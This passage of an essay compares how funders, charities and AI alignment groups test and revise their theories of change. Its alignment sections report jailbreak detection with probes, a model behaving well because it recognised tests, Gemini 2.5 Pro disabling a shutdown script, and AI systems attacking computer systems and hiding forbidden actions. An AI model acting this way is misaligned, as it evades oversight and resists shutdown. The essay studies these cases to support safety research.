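The first row matters because a school that rates nearly everyone highly has little basis for paying some teachers more or letting others go. The program therefore only weakly tested its central idea, that students learn more when schools reward and keep their best teachers. This was an implementation failure if the sites had promised ratings that distinguished stronger teachers from weaker ones, and a theory failure if the foundation had only assumed that observers would give colleagues low marks.

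Either way, the link was easy to test, because the sites' own files would have shown how the ratings were distributed as soon as the first ones came in, years before anyone could measure graduation rates. A foundation with a decision point at the end of the first year could have insisted on better ratings before paying for everything that relied on them.

The foundation changed course eight months before the final report came out. In September 2016, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg, 2016) reported interim estimates of the effects on students through 2013–14. In October 2017, Bill Gates announced that the foundation would no longer invest directly in new initiatives based on teacher evaluations and ratings. It expected to spend about $1.7 billion on American public schools over the next five years, with about 60 percent going to new curricula and to networks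 of schools that would identify their own problems and try their own solutions.

Moving that much money is strong evidence that the foundation had changed its strategy, and the foundation also deserves credit for paying for an independent evaluation that embarrassed it. It is less clear which belief it had abandoned. It might have concluded that ratings can't distinguish good teachers from weak ones, that school systems won't act on the ratings, or that better teaching isn't enough to raise graduation rates. Each conclusion would suggest a different next program.

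The new approach resembles emergent strategy. In 2014, Kania and his coauthors had used schools as an example, calling teachers' performance a complicated problem that research could solve and achievement across a whole school system a complex one. The Gates results fit the second claim better than the first, because the program had already struggled to measure good teaching and get more of it, which was supposed to be the easier stage.

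### Forecasts attached to grants

A funder can make its expectations testable with little extra work by asking staff to attach forecasts to each grant. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, included an optional section for forecasts in its internal grant write-ups. In a typical entry, staff gave a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018.

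Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 as true or false. The first of Prieto's two measures of accuracy was calibration, or whether events that staff called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. Staff were reasonably well calibrated, except that events they rated above 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight forecasts were rated that high, but if each had a 95 percent chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance of five or fewer coming true would be under 1 percent.

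The second measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always forecasts 0.5.

That is only a little better than always saying 50 percent, even though their calibration was good. About half of the forecast events happened, so the score breaks down roughly as

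0.217 ≈ 0.250 + 0.004 − 0.037

The 0.004 is a tiny penalty for poor calibration. The 0.037 is the credit for "resolution", the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, and a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.25. Staff knew how uncertain they were but could not often tell which milestones their grantees would reach. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and isn't sure spending longer would be worth it.

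The scores may overstate how accurate the forecasts were. Staff usually scored their own forecasts, and more than a third of those that had come due had not yet been scored. Some forecasts were about what the staff themselves would do, such as an 80 percent chance that they would want to renew the grant. A program officer who wants a grant approved also has a reason to write a high probability.

Forecasts like these test a theory of change only if they concern its uncertain links. Forecasting whether a grantee will hire two analysts on time does little to test whether the analysts' work will change a policy. For the reminder charity, a useful forecast would be "65 percent chance that on-time attendance is at least 4 points higher among families who get messages".

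GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews the 198 forecasts that had results so far, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Staff had been slightly too optimistic about events they considered likely, and both they and their grantees often expected things to happen sooner than they did. In January 2022, for example, GiveWell funded dispensers that let people in African villages add chlorine to their water. It gave a 60 percent chance that by April 2023 it would still estimate the program to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving cash. By then, GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update the estimate.

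GiveWell now conducts "lookbacks", which compare a past grant's results with what it expected. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses four of them. In one, on a chlorine program run by Evidence Action, the charity behind No Lean Season, only about a third as many people were using the chlorine as GiveWell had predicted. Evidence Action's routine monitoring had shown much higher use, but a separate GiveWell-funded study in Kenya suggested a problem. GiveWell then paid an outside group to repeat the monitoring in the same places, while Evidence Action ran its own independent check.

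GiveWell thinks most of the gap arose because field staff didn't follow the written procedure when choosing which households to visit or reading the chlorine tests. Each error could have been modest, since four errors that each inflate a figure by 30 percent together nearly triple it (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9).

In another lookback, GiveWell reviewed a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to vaccinate their children. GiveWell had predicted that the grant would prevent about 4,000 deaths and now estimates about 8,000, mainly because the cost per child was half what it had expected. This was partly luck, since Nigeria's currency lost value and dollars went further. GiveWell extrapolated the deaths prevented from an older trial rather than measuring them, so the lookback tested the program's costs and enrollment but not the last link in its theory. In *What We've Learned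 from Our First Lookbacks*, GiveWell discloses that it found an error in its New Incentives estimates 12 days after publishing them, and corrected the page.

The lookbacks have affected how GiveWell chooses grants. After reviewing several grants that helped governments deliver health care, its staff concluded that they should rely less on a specific, linear theory of change and more on whether the grantee has a good relationship with the government. This conclusion fits the argument made by Kania and his coauthors. But a good relationship is harder to score than a forecast, so GiveWell will need other ways to find out when its judgments are wrong.

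### GiveWell's mistakes page

GiveWell also keeps a public list of its mistakes, which had 43 entries as of its November 2025 update. One entry concerns its estimate of the value of giving out mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell assumed that only 5 percent of people would get a net from another source, based on trials about 30 years old. More recent evidence suggested that the figure could be 25 to 50 percent for children under three, which could lower the program's estimated cost-effectiveness by 15 to 30 percent.

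GiveWell says it found the problem by "red teaming", in which staff look for flaws in their own organization's work. The entry lists other programs with the same weakness and describes what GiveWell has done since, such as revising its estimates for vaccination in Nigeria and stating this assumption explicitly in its models.

A reader can learn from this entry because it names the false assumption, where it came from, how much it mattered and what GiveWell does differently now. If the reminder charity kept a list like this, it could write:

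> We assumed, on one nurse's word, that parents miss appointments mainly because they forget. We expected reminders to raise on-time attendance by 8 points, but in our test they raised it by 1. We had spent about $12,000 on messages. We should have interviewed parents first. We are spending the rest of the money on a mobile clinic and will report by next September whether it has worked.

The last sentence matters because it gives readers a date on which to ask.

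### Engineers Without Borders Canada's failure reports

EWB Canada's failure reports began in 2008, when a staff member, Nick Jimenez, asked how the organization could claim to be humble while it bragged in public and hardly mentioned its failures. He and some colleagues wrote up their own failures and handed out 100 copies at the annual meeting in January 2009, which surprised the board and the chief executive. In *Engineers Without Borders earns "Notable" distinction*, GiveWell praised the early reports for disclosing real failures rather than "quasi-failures" such as raising too little money.

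In EWB Canada's *2010 Failure Report* (2010), Owen Scott describes helping a district in Malawi track which village water points worked. The plan depended on the district valuing the data enough to keep collecting it. When officials asked for outside money to update the first survey, Scott got a partner charity to pay them a little under $200, and they did the work. Three months later, without outside money, fewer than half of the returns came in. Three months after that, the district collected nothing.

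Scott concludes that he had treated data collection as the goal and used money to get it, which hid that the district didn't want the data. From then on, the team worked only with districts that first paid for a full round of collection. This is a strategic failure, since the program's sustainability depended on an assumption that proved false. The new rule also tests that assumption well. Scott reports that districts became much more invested in the work, but gives no figures.

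### Whether published mistakes change decisions

In both examples, the change came before the publication. Scott's team had stopped bringing outside money before the report came out, and GiveWell found its error by red teaming. The published entries mostly record lessons already learned. They could still help others avoid the same mistake, but the 2017 failure report has a discouraging example. Students at Sherbrooke University had already produced a failure report on their annual sustainability event. They write that they ignored its lessons, again appointed an organizer too late and had to postpone the event by two weeks.

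Staff may also look harder for errors when they know they will have to publish. GiveWell says that writing up its research and getting feedback has sometimes changed its conclusions. The effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared similar organizations with and without a mistakes page, and those that have one may have been more careful to begin with.

Minor errors can also take space from strategic ones in published reports of mistakes. Four of the nine stories in EWB Canada's 2010 report came from its programs in Africa. In the 2017 report, five of the eight came from chapters in Canada. One of those five described a chess tournament that planned for 400 players, drew 25 and raised $250, which doesn't test any belief about how to reduce poverty.

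GiveWell's page has a subtler version of this problem. It lists the mosquito net error under "smaller issues", alongside incorrect information on its homepage and a scam that cost it $4,600. Its "major issues" include using some donors' email addresses for Facebook marketing without first letting them opt out. This ranking suits the page's purpose of listing problems that could affect how people see GiveWell's work, but a donor who wants to do the most good should care far more about the net error than about the email addresses.

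The page also lists only mistakes that GiveWell considers preventable, and its recommendation of No Lean Season isn't among them. That is defensible, since a reasonable bet can fail, but the lookbacks are a better starting point for readers who want to know which of GiveWell's theories proved wrong.

### Who can afford to publish them

Ashley Good, who wrote the foreword to the 2017 report, says that EWB Canada had not lost a single donor or partner because of its failure reports. Good had founded a consulting firm that helps organizations learn from failure, so she had an interest in that conclusion. EWB Canada also could not count the donors who read a report and never got in touch. It had unusual support from William Gates Sr., co-chair of the Gates Foundation, who wrote the foreword to the 2010 edition.

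GiveWell is in a still stronger position, because its donors come to it for candid research and a list of mistakes is evidence of candor. Other organizations that advise people on giving have copied the idea, including Giving What We Can (*Our mistakes*) and Giving Green (*Our Mistakes*, 2022). A charity that delivers vaccines has less to gain from publishing its mistakes. If the reminder charity gets most of its money from one donor, and rival charities publish only successes, it could lose the grant by publishing an honest entry.

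Foundations have the least to fear from publishing their mistakes, since they don't need anyone's money. They could also make it safer for grantees to publish theirs, for example by promising to fund another year when a grantee reports a failed test and proposes something better. Without such a promise, a grantee takes a much bigger risk by being candid than the foundation does by asking it to be.

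Some of these records are still current in 2026. GiveWell updated its mistakes page in November 2025 and was still presenting new lookbacks in June 2026, and Giving Green last updated its page in July 2025. EWB Canada appears to have ended its series with the 2017 report, its tenth. By early 2026, the web page that used to hold the series showed a letter from EWB Canada's annual report instead, and no new edition appears in the organization's news headlines, which run past its 2026 annual meeting.

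In EWB Canada's latest annual report, its chief executive, David Boroto, says that the organization was at a crossroads, that its finances showed it had to change how it operated, and that its chapters had become disconnected from the national office and from one another. His letter is franker than most annual reports, but unlike Scott, who discussed a $200 payment in Malawi, he does not explain which decisions led to this situation or what the organization had wrongly assumed.

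## A revision in alignment research: Google DeepMind's interpretability team

Research groups have theories of change too. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published results showing that its main tool had failed a test, and by the end of the year the team had announced a new strategy.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Much of their work concerns future systems that might deceive people or resist correction. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model to explain its behavior. If they succeed, developers could detect deception by a model even when its answers look harmless.

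A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. These are hard to interpret, partly because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to convert each list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuild the original from it. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list, called a latent, stands for one idea that people can understand, such as "this text contains a question mark".

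### The theory behind sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs because it thought they might make any activation readable, which would make many other problems in interpretability far easier. It did not publish its theory of change as a chain of links, but the chain would look roughly like this:

1. SAEs split a model's activations into the concepts that the model uses.
2. Researchers use those concepts to reverse-engineer how the model reaches its decisions.
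3. They can then detect deception or hidden goals in powerful models.
4. Developers act on the findings before a model does serious harm.

The first link was hard to test because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the latents. The team mostly tracked how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations and how few latents it needed. Better designs improved these scores without showing whether the plan worked, just as a charity can deliver more messages without finding out whether its program works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit that they could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be. They feel they learned little for or against the theory in the first six months after an influential Anthropic paper drew them to SAEs.

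### The 2025 test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with tasks as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make possible something that simpler methods did not. The team looked for a task that others cared about, that it could measure objectively, and that seemed to suit SAEs. It chose to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

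The simple method was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Researchers choose the weights using labeled examples, so that harmful requests get high scores. They train an SAE probe the same way, but it uses only a few of the SAE's latents, from one to 50 in this test. The team expected SAE probes to handle unfamiliar requests better, because an ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns among thousands of numbers, while a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have to rely on the relevant ones.

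The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from a different distribution, with requests from other datasets and jailbreaks the probes had not seen. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains.

The team measured a probe's accuracy as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

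| Probe | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |

Compared with the linear probe, the SAE probes did worst where the team had expected them to have an advantage. To check whether they had used the wrong SAEs, the researchers trained some further on chatbot conversations, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on activations that an SAE had rebuilt. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, because the SAE had lost information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar requests.

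SAEs did prove useful in preparing the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. (Another group found that a simpler method could reveal similar flaws.)

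### How much one failed test should count

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Looking back, they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have performed best. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case SAEs may not suit the task. Or these SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly, which better training could fix.

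Suppose a researcher gives SAEs an even chance of being a breakthrough. The researcher thinks SAEs would lose a contest like this 50 percent of the time if they were a breakthrough and 80 percent of the time if they weren't. One loss lowers the researcher's confidence from 50 percent to 38 percent, and four independent losses would lower it to 13 percent.

Studies led by Kantamneni, Farrell and Wu had also found that SAEs did poorly at other kinds of probing, at removing knowledge from a model and at steering its behavior. Kantamneni's group tested many datasets and found that SAE probes rarely outperformed other methods, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong or possibly when there were few examples. A study by Bricken found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they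 beat simple methods should be easier to find.

However, the losses were not fully independent. They all involved the SAEs of the time, so one fixable flaw could explain several. They were therefore strong evidence against those SAEs but weaker evidence against the whole idea.

The team's decision matched this evidence fairly well. The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research "for the moment", kept SAEs as one tool among several, and moved on to topics such as models trained to deceive and models that reason at length. It said it might return if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. It set no threshold for either condition, so an outsider could not tell when one had been met.

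A commenter objected that the test was unfair in a more basic way. The researchers had started with a human idea of harmful intent, labeled examples of it and then looked for it in the model. A linear probe is almost the ideal tool for that. An SAE, which learns without labels, might instead have found a slightly different concept that the model uses. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading part of it.

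That would be a better test of the first link, that SAEs find the model's own concepts. The 2025 test is still good evidence on whether SAEs help with a practical safety task for which labeled examples exist. It provides less evidence about tasks for which nobody can collect such examples. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the same discussion that interpretability could help most with these tasks. Marks had never expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model, but agreed that people who did "probably do have a big update to make".

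### The move to "pragmatic interpretability"

On December 1, 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced a broader change. The team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models completely and would work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They called this approach pragmatic interpretability.

Each project now needs a "North Star", a meaningful step toward safe AGI, and a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on today's models. The team's main example came from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behavior in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well because it recognized them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened this ability by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, and the model then misbehaved about 8 percent of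 the time. The North Star here is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to do this with a current model. The most effective pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better despite all the work that had gone into them.

Nanda and colleagues consider a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they had made progress toward the North Star. Reconstruction error failed this test. They also ask researchers to try simple methods first. For example, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

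Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but within a "time box", a limit they set in advance. The team aims for two weeks. At the end, researchers look for a proxy task that could validate their findings, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the limit once. The end of the time box is a decision point like one for a year's budget, but it covers only a few weeks of someone's time.

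The post lists two beliefs as load-bearing: that the team's main priority is making AGI go well, and that its work should produce benefits within about ten years. These are closer to goals than to claims that evidence could refute. The plan also assumes that methods that work on today's models will provide useful information about future ones. This assumption is load-bearing in a stricter sense, because the proxy tasks are of little use if it is false. Nanda and colleagues briefly defend it by arguing that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models.

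### The seven tests

Here is how the team's revision does on the seven tests for telling a disciplined revision from an excuse:

| Test | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A dated earlier version exists | Published SAE work shows what the team was doing, but neither post points to a written theory from before the test | Partial |
| It said what would count against it | The team predicted that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar requests, but published the prediction with the result and set no threshold for changing course | Partial |
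| The team gives evidence for the change | The team's own measurements, other groups' failures and some favorable results | Pass |
| The team names the assumption it changed | That SAEs would find a model's true concepts, and that researchers need near-complete reverse-engineering to be useful | Pass |
| The team considered rival explanations | It retrained the SAEs, listed several reasons they might have lost and disclosed that cleaning the data had favored the linear probe | Pass |
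| The new version can fail | Single projects can fail within weeks, but the strategy has no deadline or measure of its own | Partial |
| Money or staff moved accordingly | The team describes new projects but gives no figures for staff or computing | Probable pass |

This record is better than that of most aid programs described earlier. The team published an embarrassing result, and a longtime skeptic of the field thanked Nanda in the comments because "Most people pivot quietly."

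The last row is hard to check from outside. Three weeks after announcing the pivot, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its 2024 collection of SAEs. This fits the plan to keep SAEs as a tool, but a list of new projects doesn't show how many people work on each.

The weak results on the second and sixth tests matter most. Because the team had not said in advance what would make it give up on SAEs, it could have explained the failure away. It didn't, but readers have to rely on its good character. The December strategy has the same weakness. Nanda and colleagues write that the pragmatic approach "has already shown itself to be more promising", without saying how they measured this or what would change their minds. They could have added something like:

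> In one year we will take every method that beat simple alternatives on our 2025 proxy tasks and try it on the newest models we can study. We expect at least half to beat the simple alternatives again. If fewer than a quarter do, we will conclude that proxy tasks on current models don't predict well enough how methods will perform on future ones.

The pivot also went further than the test. The test covered only SAEs, which are one way of reverse-engineering a model, but the team gave up on complete reverse-engineering by any method. One of its other reasons was that models can compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Newer models also behave in ways that are more worth studying, and the team thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to be having an impact. Much of the pivot was therefore a judgment about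 where the team's time would do the most good, like Evidence Action's decision to close No Lean Season. That is a legitimate reason to change plans, but it does not show that the old theory was wrong.

### Objections to proxy tasks

A team can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to its real goal, which Nanda and colleagues call the North Star. They give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss a model that lies strategically. They tell researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the North Star, and to replace the proxy when it does.

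One commenter doubted that current models are good enough stand-ins for future ones. Researchers can now get some models to reveal secrets by writing the first words of the answer for them, such as "My secret plan is". The commenter expects this to stop working as models get smarter, so a contest between methods held today could pick the wrong one. The commenter suggested training a model to expect the trick and holding the contest on that model instead. One author replied that such models are useful for testing a narrow prediction, but that a real model is preferable when one shows the problem naturally. This seems right, though it leaves the team dependent on problems that current models happen to have.

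Yogesh makes a different complaint in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, that if researchers compare interpretability on every task with methods that need fewer resources, the work that survives will be whatever scored well rather than what produced understanding. The team responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it.

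### Discoveries without a theory of change

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole style of reasoning, arguing that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Researchers who consider only plans that might produce results within ten years may never do work of that kind.

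Nanda and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that it might be true. They agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. But they think too many already work this way because they enjoy it. They write that the hard part is working out which ideas are great, rather than persevering with them. Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the 2025 test, added in the comments that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps.

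Ngo's examples are both famous successes, and they support a narrower conclusion than the one Ngo draws. Newton could not have said how mechanics would be used, but his theory made predictions that astronomers could check. A researcher who doesn't know how a discovery will be useful can still say what it predicts. The team accepts this, and says a proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an experiment.

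The objection is stronger against the two-week limit. Suppose 60 percent of the directions that would eventually succeed show some promise within two weeks. A strict limit would then discard the other 40 percent. Allowing one two-week extension would cut that loss to 16 percent, if the remaining directions had the same 60 percent chance of showing promise in that time. The post describes a project by Lindsey's group that spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in a model's activations that seems to represent its "assistant" persona. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models.

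Others think the team gave up on reverse-engineering too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers turned to tools like SAEs because they wrongly believed networks pack unrelated concepts together at random. Cammarata reports that most of a network's own neurons now make sense without any such tool, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, SAEs may have failed partly because they were designed to solve the wrong problem, and their failure is weak evidence against reverse-engineering.

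Neurons may still not beat simple methods in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This resembles the 2025 result. Neurons did better at steering models, where they roughly matched trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

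### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had the same ambition as DeepMind's team. In a 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

By the end of 2026, its interpretability team had also changed course. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by splitting them into readable parts. Over the past year it has moved toward work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new research describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

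Lindsey's first reason is that safety work now needs interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more of what it is thinking. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. These reasons would hold even if the old plan were going well, because they come from a change in circumstances, like the one that led the Asia Foundation to change its advice on Nepal's electricity bill. DeepMind's team also cited changes in AI, but one of its predictions had also failed.

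Anthropic has not dropped SAEs either, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them a valuable tool in June. But its researchers now also judge new tools by what people can do with them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that translates an activation into English and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They train the system to reduce reconstruction error, the kind of measure from which DeepMind's team had learned little. But they also tested it with AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents did better with it than with the alternatives.

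The two teams still differ on when to use objective tasks. Lindsey finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, whereas Nanda and colleagues want most projects to have one early.

Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, and the post's main example was the work of Lindsey's own team, so Anthropic's shift is not independent confirmation that DeepMind's was right. Anthropic's shift also weakens one of DeepMind's arguments. Nanda and colleagues argued that one more researcher would do more good on pragmatic work than on ambitious reverse-engineering because too few people were doing pragmatic work, not that everyone should abandon reverse-engineering. They admitted in 2025 that they found it hard to tell how crowded reverse-engineering was, and it is probably less crowded now that Anthropic's team is moving away from it too.

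## How other alignment groups revise their plans

DeepMind's interpretability team could compare its tool with a simpler one on the same task. Many alignment groups work on questions that have no such test, and some keep their research private, so their revisions are harder to judge.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has changed its plan more often than most alignment groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to a 2024 strategy update from MIRI, Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. It then spent years building communities of people concerned about the risks of such AI, and from 2013 it concentrated on the mathematics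 of how an ideal agent would reason. It started a new line of research in 2017.

### MIRI's 2017 research push

In a fundraising post that December, MIRI (2017) set out its theory of change. It worked backward in eight steps from a good long-run future to its own research. Read forward and shortened, the chain is:

1. Researchers learn which approaches to AI are easiest to understand and align.
2. Leading developers steer toward those approaches.
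3. A careful project with a lead over its rivals builds an AI system that its developers understand well.
4. The project uses that system for a few engineering tasks that end the immediate danger of catastrophe.
5. Humanity then has time to work out what it wants from the future.

MIRI admitted that no existing project met its conditions for the third step. The post is a good record of what MIRI believed at the time, but it doesn't specify what MIRI's research should produce or by when.

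MIRI made forecasts about its older, public research. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rates MIRI's progress in five areas in 2015 and 2016 from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and compares the ratings with MIRI's predictions. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right, and the average error was 1 point. Predicting 3 every time would have given an average error of 1.2 points, so the forecasts were only slightly better than a constant guess. MIRI was also grading its own work. Still, few research groups publish anything like this.

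It published no such ratings for the new program, which it planned to keep private at least through late 2017. It promised to reassess the program that fall, and by December it was hiring engineers to expand its research.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, describes the program in general terms. Developers build most modern AI with gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers until it performs well, without anyone designing how it works inside. MIRI hoped to find an alternative that people could understand from the start. Soares judged progress by "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense, and conceded that few practical demonstrations would support it. The researchers were optimistic, and he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

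In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. His reasons were that insights into safe AI might also help someone build dangerous AI sooner, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about that. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more trouble for donors trying to judge the work. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the step useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

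### The 2020 verdict and the turn to policy

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. This is close to the distinction between implementation failure and theory failure, which few organizations apply to themselves so openly. He also thought the work was going too slowly to finish before AGI arrived, which is a reason to stop even if the theory is sound.

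MIRI acted on this verdict. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others explored new ideas. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to figures it published later.

After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI decided in 2023 to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In the 2024 update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gives two reasons for the change. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-4 was more impressive than some of the staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to MIRI's warnings than it had expected. For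 example, an article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Bourgon still considered such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed.

The second reason is better documented than the failure of the research, because anyone can look up how the public reacted. But getting a hearing is an early link in the chain, and the last ones require rival governments to sign an agreement and enforce it. Bourgon gave no date or measure for judging the new strategy. MIRI could have added something like:

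> Within three years, we expect at least one major government to propose formal talks on a halt. If none does, we will review whether to move half of our policy budget back to research.

In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI's staff dissented, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Thiergart wanted more empirical researchers, and technical arguments aimed at government advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. Thiergart also expected more to come from influencing the companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Readers will be able to check the regulation part of this forecast when the three years end in early 2027.

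Publishing the dissent was valuable because it gave outsiders a serious rival plan from someone who knew the organization. Most of the aid programs described earlier never published this kind of disagreement.

### How far outsiders could check the failed research

Outsiders can read MIRI's 2017 theory and 2020 verdict and follow its spending, but they can't see most of the work that failed. Suppose an outsider gives the theory behind the research a 50 percent chance of being sound. The outsider also thinks a private project like this has a 60 percent chance of ending within four years if the theory is sound, and a 90 percent chance if it is flawed. Learning that the project ended lowers the outsider's confidence in the theory only from 50 to 40 percent. A description of what the researchers tried and where they got stuck could change that confidence much more.

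Bourgon quotes the 2020 verdict in the 2024 update but doesn't choose among Soares's three explanations. MIRI may have investigated them carefully in private. It also had a reason to withhold the details, since even a failed approach could contain ideas that speed up AI. It could have avoided that risk by giving one or two outside researchers a confidential account and letting them publish their conclusions. In 2018, Soares had already mentioned the option of sharing findings with selected groups.

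MIRI has less reason to be secretive about its policy work. One reader complained that its short status report at the end of 2024 had "barely any details of things you've actually done this year". A member of MIRI's communications team agreed, explained that MIRI had spent much of the year on hiring and new teams, and said donors could reasonably wait for a proper fundraiser.

### Wentworth's "Plan" from 2021 to 2025

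The alignment researcher John Wentworth writes a post about his plan around the end of most years, which makes it much easier to see what he has changed. The two main steps in *The Plan* (2021) are to sort out basic confusions about what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals, and then to build an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them. He gave the plan "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", although his median guess was that AGI was only 10 to 15 years away.

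He expected to make faster progress than MIRI had. He thought MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees, whereas he wanted a theory that also covered bacteria, markets and people, because researchers can already study those.

He first set out to understand abstraction. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but after a short time only a few facts, such as its total energy and volume, help predict what it will do. If the world has many natural summaries like these, an AI would probably use some of the same concepts as people, and researchers could look for those concepts inside the AI.

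The latest version of *The Plan* (2025) makes it possible to compare what he expected with what he now reports:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
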